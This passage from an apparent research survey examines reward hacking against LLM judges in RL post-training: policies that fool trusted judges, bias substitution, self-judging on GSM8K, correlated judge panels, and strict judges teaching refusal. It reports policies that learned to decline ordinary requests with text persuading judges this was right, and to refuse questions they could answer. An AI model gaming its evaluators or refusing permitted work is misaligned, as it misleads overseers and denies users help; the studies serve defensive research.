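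Corrections of this kind can make stale responses useful, but algorithms designed for older responses may also work. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that one such algorithm matched or beat GRPO on mathematics and code. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), which uses an objective suited to off-policy data, reports a better trade-off between speed and quality than online DPO achieved in Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments. Researchers were still proposing new corrections in October 2026, including *COPC* (2026).

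The tests of VCPO used automatic answer checks, so they don't show how it behaves with a biased judge. Importance weights would not correct a judge's wrong verdicts, because they only adjust for how often the current policy would write a response.

### Waiting for people

Developers can shorten computing delays with more machines or better scheduling, but these don't speed up human judging. More raters can finish a batch sooner, but people still need hours or days to hand out the work, read each response carefully and check the results. The vendor contract that Lambert describes delivers labels weekly.

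Liu and colleagues' training run took six minutes per update. At that pace, a label that takes a day arrives 240 updates after the policy wrote the response, and one that takes a week arrives 1,680 updates after, which is more than their whole run. Pausing training for a day to wait for labels would leave their 64 GPUs idle for 1,536 GPU-hours. Halving the time per update would double the number of updates that pass before a label arrives.

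## Stronger judges under long training: the reasoning-judge experiment

Judges that write out their reasoning before scoring usually do better on judging benchmarks than judges that score immediately. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning judges also train better policies in runs of up to 1,200 updates.

### The trusted judge and its imitators

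The researchers needed a standard that could label a very large number of responses and later check the trained policies. They chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and treated its scores as the truth, much as Tang and colleagues had done with their "golden" model. The experiment had three stages:

1. gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 responses from other models on a scale from 0 to 9.
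2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce these scores and became the training judges.
3. Policies trained with GRPO against one of the small judges, while gpt-oss-120b scored their responses to 1,000 separate prompts at various points in the run.

The judges without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges had 1.7 to 8 billion. They first learned to imitate the trusted judge's written reasoning along with its scores, a process called distillation. They then trained with GRPO themselves, on the reward

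$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and $s$ the trusted one. A score three points off still earned 0.89, while an invalid score earned −1. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish properly, and cut malformed verdicts from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The policies were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, which their developers had already post-trained. The researchers rewarded each response with the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 gives a reward of 7.4. These fractional rewards help GRPO rank eight responses that might otherwise all get a 7.

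### Larger judges delayed the hacking

Every judge that did not reason led to severe reward hacking by the end of training, whichever policy it trained. Most policies eventually earned the full 9 points from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed this decline and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the decline.

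With the 14-billion-parameter judge, Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, and the policy still hacked the reward at all four.

A developer could still use such a judge by stopping at the peak, but only a held-out evaluator would show where the peak is.

### The policies that kept improving

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the trusted scores rose along with the training reward. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster. An experiment that stopped before then would have shown only modest, steady progress.

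The researchers then read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. The policy had learned to decline ordinary requests and to add text that persuades a judge that declining was correct.

These responses also fooled a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the Arena-Hard benchmark, uses GPT-4.1 to compare each response with one from a fixed opponent. The table gives style-corrected win rates in percent. The second row is for a Llama policy from another run, in which an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge compared responses in pairs.

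| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 8B, trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 8B, trained with the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |

Without the correction for style, the policy from the pairwise run won 99.2% and 97.2% of comparisons. It too had learned to mislead judges. An 8-billion-parameter model thus ranked beside o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, with responses that users would not want. The two Qwen policies scored lower on this benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to their different starting model.

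Warning the judge about responses written to win a high score did not help. The original prompt already included this warning, because early trials had produced such responses. The researchers then rewrote the prompt several times, adding rules aimed at this behaviour, and gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. In Online AI Feedback, adding one sentence to the prompt stopped the policy from writing the user's thanks into its answers. But that sentence changed the labels during training, whereas these rewrites came after the policy had finished training.

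### Why the trusted judge missed it

It helps to split the scores into parts. Let $Q$ be the true quality of a response, $B$ the trusted judge's error and $D$ the further error that a small judge makes when it imitates the trusted one:

$$\text{trusted score} = Q + B, \qquad \text{training score} = Q + B + D$$

A policy can raise its training score through any of the three. If it exploits $D$, the two scores diverge and the hacking shows up in the trusted judge's score, as happened with the judges that didn't reason. If it exploits $B$, both scores rise, just as they would if quality had improved.

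On this reading, a judge that imitates the trusted judge more faithfully leaves less of $D$ to exploit, so a long run ends up exploiting $B$. One comparison in the experiment is consistent with this, though the experiment doesn't prove it. Liu and colleagues trained two reasoning judges with GRPO alone, without showing them the trusted judge's reasoning. Policies trained against these judges hacked the reward in the visible way, and their scores from the trusted judge fell. The researchers conclude, more hopefully, that judges benefit from detailed supervision of their reasoning as well as their scores.

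The trusted judge was also less independent than a held-out evaluator should be, because it influenced the policies indirectly: every judge used to train a policy had been trained on its verdicts. GPT-4.1 had no such role and still gave the Llama policy high marks, so at least part of $B$ must be common to several language models. People discovered the failure by reading the responses.

### Longer reasoning and closer agreement

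Liu and colleagues measured how closely each small judge matched the trusted one on 738 responses that neither had used for training. Their measure was Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same response, and $D_e$ is the difference to expect if the scores were paired at random. They report it multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

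To test how much reasoning length mattered, the researchers distilled three 8-billion-parameter judges from the trusted judge's reasoning at low, medium and high effort. Agreement rose from 79.9 at an average of 43 tokens to 86.0 at 200 and 89.3 at 982, so most of the gain came from the first 157 extra tokens.

The last 3.4 points seemed to matter a great deal in training. Policies trained with the low-effort judge hacked the reward most severely. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies by the trusted score, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they fell short of those trained at high effort. (The low-effort judge also had fewer examples to learn from, about 125,000 compared with 165,000, so length may not explain all of its weakness.)

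### A fixed test set did not predict the outcome

Among these three judges, higher agreement was associated with higher trusted scores for the policy, but the pattern does not hold when the other judges are included. The table lists the judges by agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policy's trusted score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | fell |
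| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | fell |
| 8B, medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | in between |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| 8B, high-effort reasoning | 89.3 | high |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell |

Two judges scored about 86 for agreement with the trusted judge. The 4-billion-parameter one had learned from the trusted judge's reasoning, and the policies trained with it received high scores from the trusted judge. The 8-billion-parameter one had not, and its policies visibly hacked the reward. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the trusted judge more often than either, but its policies also hacked the reward.

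The clearest warning against relying on agreement came from the test of rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt, such as what a good answer should cover and what should lose it points. gpt-oss-120b wrote rubrics for all the prompts, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used them both when it learned to score and when it trained the policy. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before any fine-tuning, and from 87.8 to 89.7 after it. Although 89.7 was the highest agreement in the table, the policy's trusted score still fell.

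The likely reason is that the 738 test responses came from the same collection as the judges' training examples, whereas a policy in training moves towards whatever its judge overrates. Suppose one in a thousand ordinary responses is of a kind that the judge overrates. The chance that 738 responses include none of that kind is $0.999^{738}$, or about 48%, and a single one would barely change the agreement. After 1,000 updates, nearly everything the policy writes may be of that kind.

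Agreement did not predict which judge would be visibly hacked. A high "trusted score" in the table also does not show that a policy is good, since the best-documented case is the Llama policy that declined its tasks.

Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on the deceptive responses that policies discover, updating prompts and rubrics during training, and combining several judges or prompts. They tested none of these in full. Combining judges would help only if they have different weaknesses, and gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 share at least one.

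### Which biases a policy finds first

Developers who score responses by rubric have reported length bias, self-praise and flattery in their trained policies. In ordinary training they can't tell when these behaviors began, because nobody knows the true quality of each response. Wang and colleagues made this measurable by planting a known bias in a rubric-based judge. They date the start of hacking to the first step at which the training score exceeds the clean score by a set margin and the planted feature appears in a set share of the top-scoring responses. To avoid relying on one choice of thresholds, they tried 12 combinations of them and took the most common result.

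The researchers explain much of the difference in timing between runs with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

$p_1$ is the share of successful responses that contain the planted feature, and $p_0$ is the share among unsuccessful ones. A ratio above 1 means that successful responses contain the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. The last column of the table gives estimates from a detection tool described below.

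| Planted feature | Task | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) | Tool's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | health questions | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Certain words | health questions | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Certain words | following instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| A certain layout | following instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise | health questions | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
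| Self-praise | following instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

Within each task, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. Six runs are too few to establish a law, but a plausible explanation is that when good answers often contain the feature, ordinary progress makes it more common and the policy soon receives the bonus. If this holds more widely, policies will first find the biases that are hardest to tell apart from real improvement.

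How fast a habit spread after that seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce it. When Wang and colleagues asked the small Qwen model for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time with the words, the blessings and the self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the layout. The layout was also the only habit that spread slowly. A larger bonus made policies discover a bias sooner, but the layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top responses at every bonus size they tried.

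The damage did not always show up on a general benchmark. On a test of following instructions, the policy trained with the clean judge scored 33.3 and the one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, the scores were 8.5 and 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's LLM judge gives higher scores for some of the same habits, which would be a mild form of what happened to GPT-4.1.

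### Detecting hacking from the training log

The same team built an agent that reads a run's log and estimates when hacking began. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and training scores, but not the clean scores or the planted feature. It compares early responses with late ones to identify a possible shortcut, counts how often that shortcut appears at different steps, and then examines the steps around where its frequency rises more closely.

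Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the layout run, where the habit emerged so gradually that the 12 threshold combinations put its start anywhere between steps 301 and 443. A general coding agent using the same language model was off by 33 steps. A simpler monitor, which looked at a few responses from each sampled step in isolation, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Showing it the training scores did not help. A single self-praising answer can look harmless, and the habit becomes obvious only when answers are compared with earlier ones.

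Wang and colleagues put the price at about five cents per run, so cost is not an obstacle. It is less clear how well the agent would work outside the laboratory. Each run had one planted bias with a recognizable surface pattern, whereas a real judge has many overlapping biases. The comparison also included only runs in which hacking occurred, so it does not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

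People can follow the same procedure by hand. Reading only the latest high-scoring responses shows that a habit exists, but can give a badly wrong estimate of when it began. In an early trial with a different model, the agent compared little besides the first and last steps and estimated that the habit began at step 631 instead of step 116.

The agent detects hacking without correcting it. The next step that the researchers propose is to use the detected pattern to repair the reward.

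### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when such a repair removes the bias it targets, the policy may respond by relying more on another feature that the evaluator overrates.

They trained Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters for 600 steps of GRPO against a reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\text{reward} = \text{reward model's score} - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

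They trained with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. At $\lambda = 8$, the average response length fell as intended, from 204 tokens to 170. But the confidence that the policy expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the right answer had the higher confidence 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% with it. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have concluded that the correction worked.

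Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, which shows that the penalty caused both changes. Whether one change led to the other is less clear. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so the policy can save tokens by dropping hedges and lose little reward. But pressure to be brief could also lower accuracy directly, for example if the policy stops working through a question before it answers.

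### Why a test on fixed responses cannot settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues sort corrections by whether true quality rises and whether the policy shifts towards some other unwanted feature. A correction has worked if quality rises without such a shift. If both happen, the gain in quality hides a new bias. Substitution is a shift with no gain in quality, and overcorrection is a loss of quality without a shift.

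They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish these four outcomes, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set. The outcome depends on what the policy tends to write, and the fixed set does not record that. In the idealized form of training that keeps the policy close to its starting model, a penalty $p(y)$ changes the final policy from $\pi$ to

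$$\pi'(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-p(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ again sets how closely training keeps to the starting model. Take two invented policies that use the same reward model and the same length penalty, one strong enough to make short responses three times as likely relative to long ones.

| Response | Policy A, no penalty | Policy A, penalty | Policy B, no penalty | Policy B, penalty |
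|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Long and confident | 25% | 12.5% | 10% | 5% |
| Short and hedged | 25% | 37.5% | 10% | 15% |
| Short and confident | 25% | 37.5% | 40% | 60% |

The share of short responses rises from 50% to 75% for both policies. The share of confident responses stays at 50% for policy A but rises from 50% to 65% for policy B, because B's short responses were already mostly confident. A test of the corrected reward model on stored responses would give the same result for both policies.

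Length and flattery are real features that are linked in this way. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people who described a personal conflict in which other readers had found them at fault. The responses that sided with the person describing the conflict were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore make a policy more flattering, although flattery did not change significantly in the GRPO runs.

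The researchers also re-tested a published method for removing the effect of response length from a reward model's scores. Across a whole set of chat responses, the correlation between score and length, averaged over five reward models, dropped from 0.316 to 0.037. Within single prompts, however, the four strongest reward models now preferred shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original preference for longer ones. Best-of-N and GRPO both compare responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the one that affects the policy. When the adjusted models picked the best of several responses, length-controlled win rates rose in two cases and fell in two, and in one case accuracy on GSM8K math problems dropped by 3.6 points.

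Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough to show that its correction had worked without creating another problem. Twelve reported better policies, but not what happened to the features their corrections hadn't targeted.

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing the correction on a policy's own responses. Developers should run the corrected reward in Best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and report true quality, length, confidence and flattery before and after. If quality falls, they should try weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful for judging quality. Even if the test finds no problem, the policy may still have moved towards a feature that the developers didn't measure.

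## Judges that do not have the answer: two experiments

In the reasoning-judge experiment, the trusted scores came from another language model, which the policies also learned to fool. Questions with known answers allow a stricter check, because researchers can train a policy on a reference-free judge's verdicts, keep the answer key out of training, and then count how many of the answers the judge accepted are right. Two preprints from 2026 do this. One studies a judge that accepted too many wrong answers, and the other studies judges that rejected too many right ones.

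### A model that judged its own arithmetic

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models answer the school word problems of GSM8K and judge their own answers. The main experiment used a model with 4 billion parameters and two rounds of training:

1. Sample four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. Have the same model score each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the solution, and accept scores of at least 0.5.
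3. Pair an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question.
4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

Zhou then compared the model's answers to 1,319 test questions with the solutions, which had played no part in training. Over three runs, the pass rate (the share of answers that the judge accepts) rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on average. Accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20.

On a subset of 128 test questions, the untrained model accepted 65% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterward, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. The later wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty.

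DPO didn't cause the problem either. When Zhou replaced the judge with an exact check of the final answer, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. In the same comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 0.14 and left accuracy flat.

### What a pass rate is made of

A judge can accept an answer because it is right, or accept it by mistake. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the judge's true-positive rate (the share of right answers it accepts) and $f$ its false-positive rate. Then

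$$\text{pass rate} = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $t$ was 0.964 and $f$ was 0.651. Right answers contributed 0.20 to the pass rate and wrong answers 0.51, so 72% of the accepted answers were wrong. In the run that Zhou describes in most detail, $f$ then rose to 0.906 while $t$ stayed the same. With accuracy at about 0.20, this gives a pass rate of about 0.92.

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the gap between what the judge accepts and what is right:

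$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a$$

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, and then it equals the policy's error rate. This bound follows from the definitions, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, so it isn't falsifiable, although Zhou calls it that. An experiment can show how close training comes to the bound, and here it came very close, with a gap of 0.735 out of a possible 0.791.

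In the theory of Rad and colleagues, the difference $t - f$ is the quantity $J$ that determines whether a policy improves. It fell from 0.31 to 0.06 during training. The judge's signal was useful at first but mostly disappeared, because the policy's wrong answers came to score almost as well as its right ones.

### The part played by low accuracy

Qwen3-4B normally scores much higher than 21% on school mathematics. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning and telling it to return only a final answer and a brief trace of its working. As a result, the policy produced many wrong answers that the judge might accept. The next table shows the results in other settings.

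| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B model, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B model, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The headline result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary model would go wrong on GSM8K. With reasoning switched on, the gap was under 0.09, although this was a single run on a variant of the dataset. A small gap also doesn't mean that the judge is good. By the end of that run, the judge was accepting 54% of the wrong answers, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers.

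A policy that reasons freely can still pass too many of its own wrong answers on tasks that are hard for it. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved about 30% of recent programming problems with full reasoning. When it judged its own programs before any training, its pass rate was 0.275 above its accuracy. The gap reached 0.59 when the judge picked the best of 16 programs for each problem, and 29% of the chosen programs worked, compared with 27% for a single attempt.

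Results also varied between runs. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Written-out solutions and stronger judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a separate test on GSM8K in which two small Qwen2.5 policies wrote out their solutions. Wang trained the policies with GRPO against a fixed judge for 150 to 250 updates. The table gives results, in percent, on 200 test problems after 150 updates for three Qwen2.5 judges and a control that used the true answers as the reward.

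| Reward | 0.5B policy: accuracy | Answers accepted | 1.5B policy: accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 47 to 68 | 61 | 66 to 78 |
| 1.5B judge | 9 | 100 | 43 | 99 |
| 3B judge | 25 | 91 | 59 | 90 |
| 7B judge | 33 | 58 | 61 | 78 |
| True answers | 32 | n/a | 65 | n/a |

Acceptance rose with every judge, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. In the control, where the reward was based on the true answer, the larger policy gained about 5 points, so the judge was what held it back. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even in the control, so its flat accuracy under the 7-billion-parameter judge may have other causes.

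Larger judges were harder to fool, at least within one model family. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

The top row of judges also shows a limitation of Zhou's table, which uses accuracy before training to compute the largest possible gap. This ceiling holds only if training doesn't lower accuracy. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy had a ceiling of 0.67 but finished training with a gap of 0.91.

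### Why a panel accepted the same mistakes

If each judge has its own weaknesses, requiring several to agree should filter out most mistakes. Zhou tested this by showing the policy's answers to judges not used in training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
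| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The policy had trained only on its own verdicts, but the other models also accepted many of its new mistakes. After training, the unanimous panel accepted 55% of wrong answers, barely less than Llama did alone. It accepted only 64% of right answers, so its verdict was weak evidence of whether an answer was right.

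Before training, three judges with these error rates and unrelated mistakes would all have accepted the same wrong answer about 24% of the time. The actual figure was 44%. Zhou explains this by a shared signal, namely how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible and each judge accepts 90% of those, but only 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. Three unrelated judges would agree to accept 12.5%, whereas these three agree on

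$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9^3 + 0.1^3) = 36.5\%$$

If training teaches the policy to make all of its mistakes plausible, the figure rises to 73%. No voting rule that counts acceptances prevents this increase, whether it requires one judge, a majority or all of them, because all the judges become more likely to accept wrong answers at the same time.

Training against the panel increased the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted, from 41% to 73%, without changing accuracy. The share accepted by a Qwen3 14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

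Panels share errors outside training too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models carries about as much information as 2.2 independent voters, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten open models at 3.5. A standard formula shows how quickly the loss sets in. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

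independent judges, which is about 3.6 for ten judges at a correlation of only 0.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that choosing judges from different model families did not remove the shared errors.

### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on the 128-question subset. Zhou then required it to write "My answer:" and its own answer before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, about one wrong answer in a set this small. The judge could see the policy's answer in both versions.

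The match rule explains why this can work. If the judge reaches its own answer without any influence from the policy's, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. So

$$f \le 1 - k$$

where $k$ is the judge's own accuracy on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them when it worked without seeing the policy's answer, which puts the ceiling at 7%. A rate of 71.9% is far above that, and Zhou concludes that the visible answer was swaying the judge.

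A simpler possibility is that the scoring judge never did the calculation. It could write at most 256 tokens, in a format that put the score before the explanation. In the Gemma runs, the judge that had to solve the problem could reason first and write up to 2,048 tokens. The tests therefore don't fully separate the benefit of committing to an answer first from the benefit of doing more work.

For training, Zhou went further and hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem. Across three runs, this method accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. It prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

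The judge in effect writes its own reference answer, so it has to be able to solve the problem, which is the limit Krumdick and colleagues found for such references. Zhou's setup made this easy by letting the judge, but not the policy, reason about the questions. On the programming problems, committing to an answer first reduced the gap of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23 but increased that of a 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 0.59 to 0.64. The method also needs a final answer that can be matched exactly, which summaries and advice don't have.

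A judge's own beliefs can also lead it to reject correct answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge without the source material wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. The paper attributes the increase to the judge forming its own answer to the question and marking down anything that differed.

### Where a judge without the answer was good enough

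Not every reference-free judge fails this way. *RLSR* (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judge its own solutions to simple integration problems. It made each kind of error about 10% of the time, and these rates stayed roughly constant while the policy improved. Its $J$ was therefore about 0.8, far above the 0.31 at which Zhou's judge started.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy using a much larger judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that when it gives answers a 0.8 probability of being right, about 80% of them should be. The policy's reward was this probability. After 100 GRPO updates, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.9%.

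When the two researchers trained the policy only on problems it usually failed, the judge became overconfident. It gave the policy's answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy scored 74.1% when trained with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance. These results fit Zhou's identity, in which false positives matter more as accuracy falls. Both researchers work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge, and the runs were short.

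### Teaching a model when to answer

A judge can avoid most false positives by being strict. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examines how that strictness affects the policy. In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance taught Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each run used 750 questions and 120 GRPO updates, followed by a test on about 750 other questions.

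The reference-free judges had 8 to 13 billion parameters and gave each answer a probability of being right. They accepted answers above a threshold that the researchers set. The researchers named the stricter thresholds after the share of the untrained policy's answers that the judge accepts, so the "35% cut" accepts roughly 35%. At the "key-matched" cut, the judge accepts as many answers as match the answer key. The table shows a Qwen3.5 judge's results on Llama's answers to questions from PopQA, one of three trivia datasets.

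| Setting | Threshold | Answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 80% | 13% | 49% |
| Key-matched cut | 0.80 | 64% | 26% | 18% |
| 50% cut | 0.94 | 49% | 42% | 6% |
| 35% cut | 0.98 | 37% | 56% | 2% |

With the default threshold, the policies learned to answer almost everything, including questions they got wrong, which is why a developer would make the judge stricter. But a stricter judge also rejects right answers. About 83% of Llama's answers were right, so any judge that accepts only 37% of all answers must reject at least $1 - 0.37/0.83$, or 55%, of the right ones. A different judge with the same acceptance rate could reject different right answers, but it could not reject a smaller share than this.

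### Eleven rejected capitals

Llama's training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, and it answered 12 of them correctly. The Qwen3.5 judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers at the 35% cut. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic even though it gave that answer a probability of 0.96, just below the threshold.

The researchers then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, it gave the correct capital for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. Afterwards, it replied "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 former states, including the Roman Empire, the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, but for only 1% of the present-day ones.

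Llama still had the knowledge to answer most of the questions it had refused. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them.

Strictness alone explains part of the loss. Llama refused about half of these capitals after training with an answer key that also rejected right answers at random, often enough to produce the same overall rate of refusals as the judge. Qwen2.5 refused 82% of them after training with the judge and about 19% after training with the random rejections.

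To test whether the twelve verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance removed the judge from training. They copied a Mistral judge's rejections onto the training questions and then changed only its verdicts on the twelve capitals. They ran each version twice.

| Rejected, out of the twelve | Known former-state capitals that Llama refuses | That Qwen2.5 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
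| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four verdicts among 750 training questions were enough to make Llama refuse most questions in the category. The effect was even clearer in a lenient version, which copied the Qwen3.5 judge at the key-matched cut. Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them, with three runs each.

The policies also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges did. When Llama named a capital correctly, one judge, OLMo 2, rejected the answer 84% of the time for former states and 46% of the time for present-day ones. The Llama policies trained with that judge refused to answer 89% of the time for former states and 5% of the time for present-day ones. GRPO reinforces whichever reply does better on average for a recognizable kind of question, so the policy stops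 answering a kind of question if the judge rejects most of the answers to it.

### Why the averages look normal

In the lenient version of the test, Llama replied "I don't know" to 8% of ordinary test questions when the grader had accepted the twelve answers and to 6% when it had rejected them. Someone monitoring only this rate would not notice that a whole category had been lost.

The category is too small to be noticeable in the average score. Only 11 of the 750 PopQA test questions were about former-state capitals that Llama knew. Refusing all 11 instead of answering them would lose half a point of reward each, lowering the average by 0.7 on a scale of 100. The measured difference was larger (71.4 against 74.1), but it's impossible to tell from the averages which questions caused it.

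A strict judge also changes which questions are refused more than it increases the number of refusals. Across all three datasets, policies trained with a judge at the 35% cut refused 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same overall abstention rate. The judge-trained policies refused more of the kinds of questions their judges doubted and fewer of the others.

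As with capitals, the judges had rejected many right answers to questions that asked which country a place is in. Policies trained with the judges refused 83% of new questions of this kind on which Llama had shown high confidence, compared with 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

A panel of five judges didn't help here either. The judges doubted the same answers, so their majority vote, set to the same strictness, still rejected 10 or 11 of the twelve capitals. Llama then refused 95% of the questions in that category and Qwen2.5 refused 85%.

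Developers can look for such a blind spot before training. Yue and Vance suggest having the judge score the answers that the untrained policy gives most consistently, then counting rejections by kind of question. For Llama at the two strictest cuts, the kinds with more rejections tended to be those on which the trained policies later refused more answers (rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.50). The correlation was only 0.14 at the key-matched cut. The developer also has to choose the right kinds of question to compare. Questions about capitals, for example, had few rejections overall because most of them concerned familiar countries.

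### Accepted mistakes stayed with their questions

False positives behaved differently. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern a policy could learn. The policies instead memorized individual wrong answers that the grader accepted. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to training questions but only 35% to 36% of their wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

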